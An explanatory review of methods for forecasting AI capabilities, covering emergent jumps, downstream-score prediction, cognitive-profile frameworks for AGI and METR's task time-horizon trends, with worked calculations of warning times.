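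The result is less alarming than a sudden jump because scores rose gradually after the threshold. These tests would give some warning once loss fell below 2.2, but none before that. The 2.2 threshold also cannot be applied directly to models trained on different data, because their loss values are not comparable.

The flat stretch may also occur simply because the model hasn't learned the test's answer format. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that scores on MMLU jump when a model learns the multiple-choice format. A model that has learned some history but can't express its answer as a letter would score no better than one that has learned none, even though another kind of question could bring out what it has learned.

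Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute jumps to chance. Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on luck.

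The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not cause it. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on MMLU. They took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset some of its final layers to random values, and retrained it 80 times with different seeds. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, some of the models scored near zero and the rest scored 25 percent or more. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the split was largely between models that gave valid answers and models that did not. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at least about 25 percent every time.

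*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces the same randomness to events inside the models, using ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. An ability appeared sharply during training when a model learned the task's key attention patterns, which determine the parts of the text it uses to produce the next token.

In the addition experiment, some models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. A developer who trained many small models could therefore take a rare success as a warning of what larger models would do reliably. But training many large models is prohibitively expensive, and the evidence comes from toy tasks and partly reset models. With a single run at each size, a failure could mean that the ability is out of reach or that the run was unlucky.

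### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Training loss is highly predictable, so one can forecast a future model's test score by predicting its loss and converting that into a score, but the conversion is the weak step. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined it question by question for five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. One was ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. For about 90 percent of its questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of computing used in training. When they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the listed options only, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40 percent.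 It fell again when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

Predictability is lost because of how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40 percent. If it divides the other 60 percent evenly among three wrong options, it gets the question right. If it puts all 60 percent on one of them, it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the model will treat each wrong option, and averaging over many questions does not cancel out the errors. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. This paper, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also worked on, qualifies their earlier advice that continuous scores are probably better for forecasting.

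In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often a simple curve fits the relationship between a model's loss and its task score. The curve fitted well on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 61 percent, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied noisily, showed no trend, or jumped. Since jumps were only one of these patterns, the 61 percent figure doesn't measure how common emergence is.

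Lourie and colleagues also found that the same task could show different trends for different research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's models improved smoothly while another's rose and fell. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a reading test, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but the trend appeared over a wider range. Some irregularity therefore comes from how researchers run the experiment. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make forecasts more reliable.

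A later review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way an average can mislead: as models grow, results on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions, so the average appears unchanged.

All these methods have trouble when every existing model still scores no better than random guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed that case by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning lets weaker models score better than guessing, and that using more examples extends this to even weaker models.

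They used this to forecast when models would manage without fine-tuning. Working with partly trained versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters, they fine-tuned each version on different amounts of data and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise. They then fitted a curve of the form

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and k, a and C are constants. To get a forecast for an ordinary model, they read off the value of E when D is as small as the handful of examples in a prompt. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

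The method worked on all four benchmarks they tried, but further ahead on some than on others. They measured how far ahead a forecast reached by how much more computing it took to train the first model with the ability than to train the best model used in the forecast.

| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the computing |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
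| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The number of months' notice depends on how fast developers scale up. If the computing used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a factor of 4.3 would give about a year's notice and a factor of 1.9 less than six months. If people needed 11 months to respond, as in the earlier example, the forecasts for MMLU and GSM8K would have come just in time and the other two too late. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of OpenAI's factor of 1,000, which applied to an ability that smaller models already showed.

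Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all the Llama 2 models scored close to zero, including the largest, with 70 billion parameters. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.

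Fine-tuning is a promising way to look for a specific dangerous ability before it appears. But someone must first think of the ability and collect examples of it, so fine-tuning would not reveal an ability that nobody was looking for. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and for models trained in substantially different ways.

### When the gains come from reinforcement learning

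Training methods have changed since most of this research. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Forecasts based on the original training run can miss the effect of this later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can change task scores substantially even when the computing used for the original run stays the same.

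Researchers have also started to make forecasts for the reinforcement learning stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 processor-hours. As computing increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The researchers extended such a curve to predict a single run of 100,000 processor-hours, and the result followed it closely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a formula to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on mathematics, and used it to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

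These results are encouraging for developers deciding whether a longer run is worth the money. They are more limited as advance warning, because each predicts how far a known method will go on a known kind of problem. The first study found a consistent trend on competition mathematics outside its training data, but a program can check the answers to mathematics problems, and much ordinary work can't be checked that way. According to the same study, the field still lacks forecasting methods for reinforcement learning comparable to those for the original training. The curves also require access to the training run, which outsiders seldom have.

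### Which value makes an ability useful

A smooth score shows that an ability is improving, but it gives warning only if people know in advance the score at which the ability becomes useful. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits right is useless, even though partial credit would give it 90 percent. Snell and colleagues similarly observe that the measure that matters for policy is often all-or-nothing.

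Suppose a job has ten steps and becomes worth giving to a machine once the machine completes half of its attempts without a mistake. That happens when p, the chance of getting each step right, reaches about 0.93. If p rises by 0.02 a month and people need 11 months to respond, they must start when p is 0.71. At that point the machine completes the whole job only about 3 percent of the time, and most observers would probably call it useless.

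Now suppose that checking the result is easy, so that one success in ten attempts is enough. The ability becomes useful when p is about 0.79, and people have to act when p is 0.57. At that point the all-or-nothing score is about 0.4 percent, and a 100-question test would give a score of zero about seven times in ten. The right alert level differs between the two cases because the use differs, even though the machine and its rate of improvement are the same.

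Easy checking matters particularly for dangerous abilities. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt has worked and can have a program try again thousands of times. A pass rate of one in 10,000 may already be useful to that person, so the alert level would have to be lower still. If a single failure would be very serious, a ten-step job may need a success rate of 99 percent, which requires p to be about 0.999. Choosing the value requires knowing the work and the people who would use the machine. For human-level AI, one possible basis is how well ordinary adults do on the same tasks.

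## Scoring a system against the range of human mental abilities

Human-level AI has to manage every ordinary kind of mental work, so no single test can show how close a system is to that level. A cognitive profile scores the system on each mental ability and compares the scores with a human baseline. To use a profile as a warning, people have to trust the separate scores and decide how far an uneven set of scores is from human level.

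Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, a 2023 forerunner by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rated performance and breadth separately, so a chess program could be superhuman and still narrow. It set "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. To earn a level, a general system had to reach it on most cognitive tasks, but it could fail completely on the rest.

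### How DeepMind's framework builds a profile

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Morris, replaced "most tasks" with a list of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and switching approach). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties. The group hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

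Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real work uses knowledge that people usually gain through education. Finally, testers combine the task scores within each faculty and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

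According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that scores below the human median on any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real settings. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many of them, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds. If people's scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, which is near the usual figure for human mental tests, only about one person in eleven meets it. If a score below the median counts as a significant weakness, most of the sample would have one. An AI system could therefore do the full range of an ordinary adult's mental work and still not meet the standard.

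Percentiles also hide early progress. Suppose people average 90 out of 100 on a task, with a standard deviation of 4, so about two thirds of them score between 86 and 94. A system that improves from 40 to 80 stays below the 1st percentile, but another 14 points move it to the 84th. This is the same false jump that all-or-nothing scoring produces, and it is worst on tasks that nearly everyone finds easy. To give advance warning, testers would need to publish the raw scores as well.

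The framework leaves out some things that affect how useful a system is, including its speed and tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring these separately. They also say that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system on the work it will do.

### Missing tests and results since March 2026

The paper's three system profiles are all hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues considered existing benchmarks insufficient because many of the good ones are public and their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition has large gaps.

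To fill the gaps, DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, with entries due by April 16. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by one entrant, describes a planning test that scores answers from 0 to 100 against a known best solution, so a poor plan still earns some credit.

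*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that won the executive functions track. In one group of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one of these games, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, described its half-built farm as a critical mistake and then kept building it. In the other group, creatures with hidden strengths and weaknesses fight each other. One model found a good match-up on its third turn but kept checking the alternatives until the rules had changed.

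These failures show which part of planning broke down, but they don't give a percentile. Only five people tested the games, and although all five found them trivial, a sample of five can place a system only at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent.

The contest's overall results are harder to assess. nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that online critics attacked another winning entry as AI-written. That complaint is about the judging, and a test with AI-written text could still be sound. The contest may also conflict with the framework, which calls for private tasks, because Kaggle intended the results of its contests to be open source, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026).

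*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 review, concludes that it is unclear how far language models can show or acquire metacognition, and whether they do more than reproduce memorised patterns.

In November DeepMind released another test, Humanity's First Exam. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a measure of reliability over 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that it checks whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time. An average score can hide inconsistent answers. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has only about a 60 percent chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

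The lack of a full profile mattered in September, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It lists Astra's scores of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. But nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The two scores also have no common human baseline, so they can't show whether Astra's computer use is further from human level than its mathematics.

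### A single score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored real systems five months before the DeepMind framework. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is a more demanding standard than that of an ordinary capable adult. It adds that a score of 100 percent means mastery of everything tested, which a college degree would not guarantee.

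Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10 points out of 100. Psychologists built the theory from about a century of factor analysis of human test scores. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it.

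| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on one, long-term memory storage. A typical storage question requires the model to recall the ending of a novel draft the user shared the day before. The models also scored zero on parts of abilities where their totals were above zero. Both earned all 4 of their memory retrieval points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the 4 available for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape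 folds into a cube.

A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had no score. Another ten points came from mathematics and from reading and writing, which reached their maximum and cannot raise the total further. The old trend can therefore continue only if other abilities start to improve faster.

The paper scores only these two models, and both are now old. The same group has not published a comparable assessment of the systems available in December 2026, so the 57 percent score is weak evidence of what AI can do today.

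The method describes tasks and gives examples, and a person, rather than an automatic benchmark, judges whether the system can do them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach different totals. But graders can use the best tests available at the time, and a developer can't pass by training on one fixed set of questions.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so nobody can declare success by choosing only the abilities a system does well on. But it points out that a definition can cover many abilities without requiring a system to transfer its skills to new conditions.

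Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues did the same and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57. Physical skills make a larger difference. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight, so a system with perfect mental abilities but no body would score 50 percent on that scale.

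### What an average implies about distance

Even with agreed weights, there are several ways to combine ten scores. The ordinary mean adds them and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which makes low scores count for more. The minimum is the lowest score. Suppose that human level means at least 90 on every ability:

| Profile | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
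|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nine at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The system with nine abilities at 90 and one at 10 has a mean of 82, which makes it look close to human level. The mean is only 8 points short of 90, but the weak ability has to gain 80. Even a mean of 90 wouldn't show that a system had reached human level, because a system with nine perfect scores and no memory would have the same mean as a human-level one.

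The minimum gives the right verdict, since it reaches 90 only when every ability does. But it gives the system with nine strong abilities the same score as one that is poor at everything. If nine abilities rose from 10 to 90 while the tenth stayed at 10, someone tracking only the minimum would see no change.

The geometric mean of 72 is a compromise that rises when either strong or weak abilities improve. Doubling the weak score from 10 to 20 raises the geometric mean from 72 to 77, but the ordinary mean only from 82 to 83. A score of 72 doesn't mean that the system is 72 percent of the way to human level in time or effort, because the score depends on how testers scale each ability, and a point of memory need not take as much research as a point of mathematics.

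Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total for uneven profiles. His argument is that general intelligence requires competence at everything essential, and that an ordinary mean lets great strength in one area make up for total failure in another. He uses a family of averages

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. The profile with nine scores of 90 and one of 10 gets about 70.

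GPT-5's score falls from 58 percent, Fourati's figure for the ordinary mean, to 24 percent, and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 7 percent. Fourati thinks the lower scores are more realistic because they are close to the models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks. For example, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

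A more serious problem is how the method handles zero. A true geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing them with 1 percent instead would raise that mean to about 39 and the combined score by half, from 24 to about 36, even though no tester could distinguish an ability at 1 percent from one at a millionth.

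Strict averages can also make scores jump suddenly. Fourati simulates a "GPT-6?" that differs from GPT-5 only in memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30. The ordinary mean rises by 3 points, while his combined score more than doubles, to roughly 55. He takes this as evidence that fixing the weakest ability brings disproportionate gains. But the formula guarantees such a gain, so the simulation can't show that the system would be twice as capable.

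Counting how many tasks a system passes avoids these formulas. According to AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. However, a system could meet that threshold and completely fail the other two.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile. They give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but has no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. For advance warning, the profile is more useful if it comes with a rate of change for each ability. If the trends continue, then

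months left = the largest value, across all abilities, of (human level − score) / points gained per month

In the example, the weak ability needs to gain 80 points, which takes 40 months at 2 points a month and 8 months at 10 points a month. Every average in the table is the same in both cases, so none of them can be used to predict the date.

### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

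Psychologists have found that people who do well on a short memory test tend to do well at other things, including reasoning, so a person's score is evidence of their wider abilities. The same inference can fail for a machine. GPT-4 earned full marks for working memory with text but scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning. A language model can keep a whole list in its input, so a test that strains a person's memory may be easy for it.

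Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they don't infer reasoning from memory, because they test both. But they still have to infer reasoning as a whole from a few tasks, so the problem remains within each ability. They gave GPT-5 a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback, which they illustrate with a card-sorting test. Yet Haznitrama and colleagues used a text version of that test, and several models scored in the human range. Differences in the models, the format or the grading could explain the conflicting results, and any of these would make the zero a poor guide to how far off the ability is.

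To reduce this risk, Burnell and colleagues want to use several formats for every faculty. They also judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how, so an unfamiliar internal method is no objection. Still, they accept that researchers have yet to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to real work. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the developer of Turn Bench, makes the same criticism of that benchmark. It says that decades of research connect human tests with professional success, but that there is little comparable evidence for language models.

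A system's score for memory can depend heavily on whether testers care how it does the task. A system with no lasting memory can keep long notes and reread them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to cover for a missing ability. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. But they accept that a history test stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet.

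The practical difference can be large. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 percent to 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. The second score matters more to people worried about what AI can do in the world, because users can run the system that way. The first may better indicate how the model would perform without that aid. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that notes will eventually fail as a replacement for memory, and a test of work lasting several weeks could settle whether they are adequate.

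### Which people set the standard

The threshold for human-level performance depends on which people a system is compared with. "Levels of AGI" used skilled adults, the 2026 framework uses adults with a secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult without testing a sample of people. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of levels, according to AGI Society, which does not say whether this was in the standard set-up. The official baseline is the second-best of ten players, so a system could clearly beat the typical player and still fall short of it.

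Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. According to The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, which is close to the framework's definition, but almost nobody in the framework's sample would pass his test. "The abilities humans have" can mean those of an ordinary adult or the best that any human has managed, and AI could reach the first level many years before the second.

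Publishing the full range of human results would let readers choose which score to treat as the threshold for human-level ability. Disagreement over the threshold matters less the faster systems improve. If two proposed thresholds are 8 points apart, a system gaining 4 points a month reaches the second two months after the first, while one gaining half a point a month takes 16 months.

### How quickly the last gap might close

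Progress on a missing ability has been fast in some cases and slow in others. In the summer of 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) described ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that rewards learning on the fly, as easy for people but hard for current AI. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent in the more favourable of two set-ups. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7 out of 10, but the scores for memory storage and for avoiding invented facts stayed at zero.

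In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought these barriers made a score of 100 percent unlikely within a year. They suggested that a memory module might work by continually adjusting part of the model, which would change the model's design. Scores may not rise gradually before such a design works. If the abilities depend on one another, as in the synergy argument, the new memory could also raise several other scores at once.

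This limits the use of an alert level on the weakest ability. Suppose memory storage stays at zero until someone finds a method, then rises by 10 points a month toward a human level of 90. It reaches that level in nine months, less than the 11 months people needed in the earlier example. No score on memory could give enough warning, so the alert would have to depend on the other abilities, perhaps by requiring action once only one or two abilities remain below human level. But if memory then took ten years to solve, that alert would have come years too early.

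## Measuring by the length of human tasks, and reading a date off the trend

Points on a memory test have no natural size, so it is hard to tell how much work gaining the next ten points will take. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A task can take a person two seconds or two months, so the scale has no obvious top, and models from 2019 and 2026 can be compared on a single graph. Forecasters often extend the line on that graph to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

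### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, a researcher or expert estimates it.

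A model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same curve:

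horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in late 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record, but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Those figures imply a β of roughly 0.58. With that β, the model would succeed on about 94 percent of three-minute tasks and 28 percent of 24-hour tasks, and its 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons. Thomas Kwa, who was a main author on METR's original study, explained in a 2026 note for METR that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty.

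A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

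The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who knew the code would often be much faster. METR also requires a long task to be a single connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem, rather than a collection of shorter tasks, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems.

### How the doubling time changed

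METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 were single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks from the HCAST collection, and seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours. The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, about five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It had doubled about every seven months.

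Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* quotes the study's projection that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, and Kwa says the original trend reaches that length in 2030.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision made that January. It enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The long-run trend did not change, but the recent trend became steeper.

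| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR usually rounds 196 days up to seven months. The revised figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

Much of the change in the lower rows came from the new tasks, since METR was mostly remeasuring the same models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the faster recent pace was already visible with the original tasks, so the revision did not create it.

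METR's next large update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. It put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

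### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, count the doublings that remain and multiply by the doubling time:

months left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Going from 27 hours to 167 is a 6.2-fold increase, or about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine months, which puts month-long software tasks in the late summer of 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months, which puts them in mid-2028.

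Nine months is less than the 11 that people needed in the earlier example to test, decide and prepare. On an exponential trend, the alert level has to satisfy

alert level < target horizon / 2^(months needed / doubling time)

If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the limit is 20 hours, which public models have already passed. If it is seven months, the limit is 56 hours, and the alert would still be about seven months away.

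If every horizon is too long by the same factor, correcting the error leaves the slope of the trend unchanged and only makes the forecast date later by a fixed number of months.

| If true horizons are shorter by a factor of | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 | 19 months | 37 months |

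At the current pace, even a 40-fold error in METR's horizons shifts the date by less than two years, later if the true horizons are shorter and earlier if they are longer.

These calculations assume that progress continues at a constant rate and that the longer tasks are comparable with the shorter ones, and either assumption could be wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow as fast. METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth a year, but the predicted slowdown may yet come.

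The shape of the curve is also disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements fit more than one kind of growth. METR answers that an exponential curve fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is reasonable for describing the past, but an S-shaped curve looks exponential until growth starts to slow.

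*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that multiplying human time by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

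Leading models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Some of the speed-up after 2023 may therefore come from the scale. But all the growth after o1 was above the easy stretch, and task length still rose from 40 minutes to 27 hours by November 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 23 months, or about one every four months.

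### When the long tasks run out

METR's horizon estimates become less certain once a model solves most of the longest tasks, because the results no longer show where it would start to fail. On an ordinary benchmark, saturation instead appears as scores bunched near the top. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval imply dates 13 months apart for reaching any given horizon.

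METR's staff were open about the uncertainty in these estimates. Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of the earlier Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The fitted curve can also give strange results near the edge of the test. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it drops to 50 percent at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80 percent horizon, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty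 than the choice of curve.

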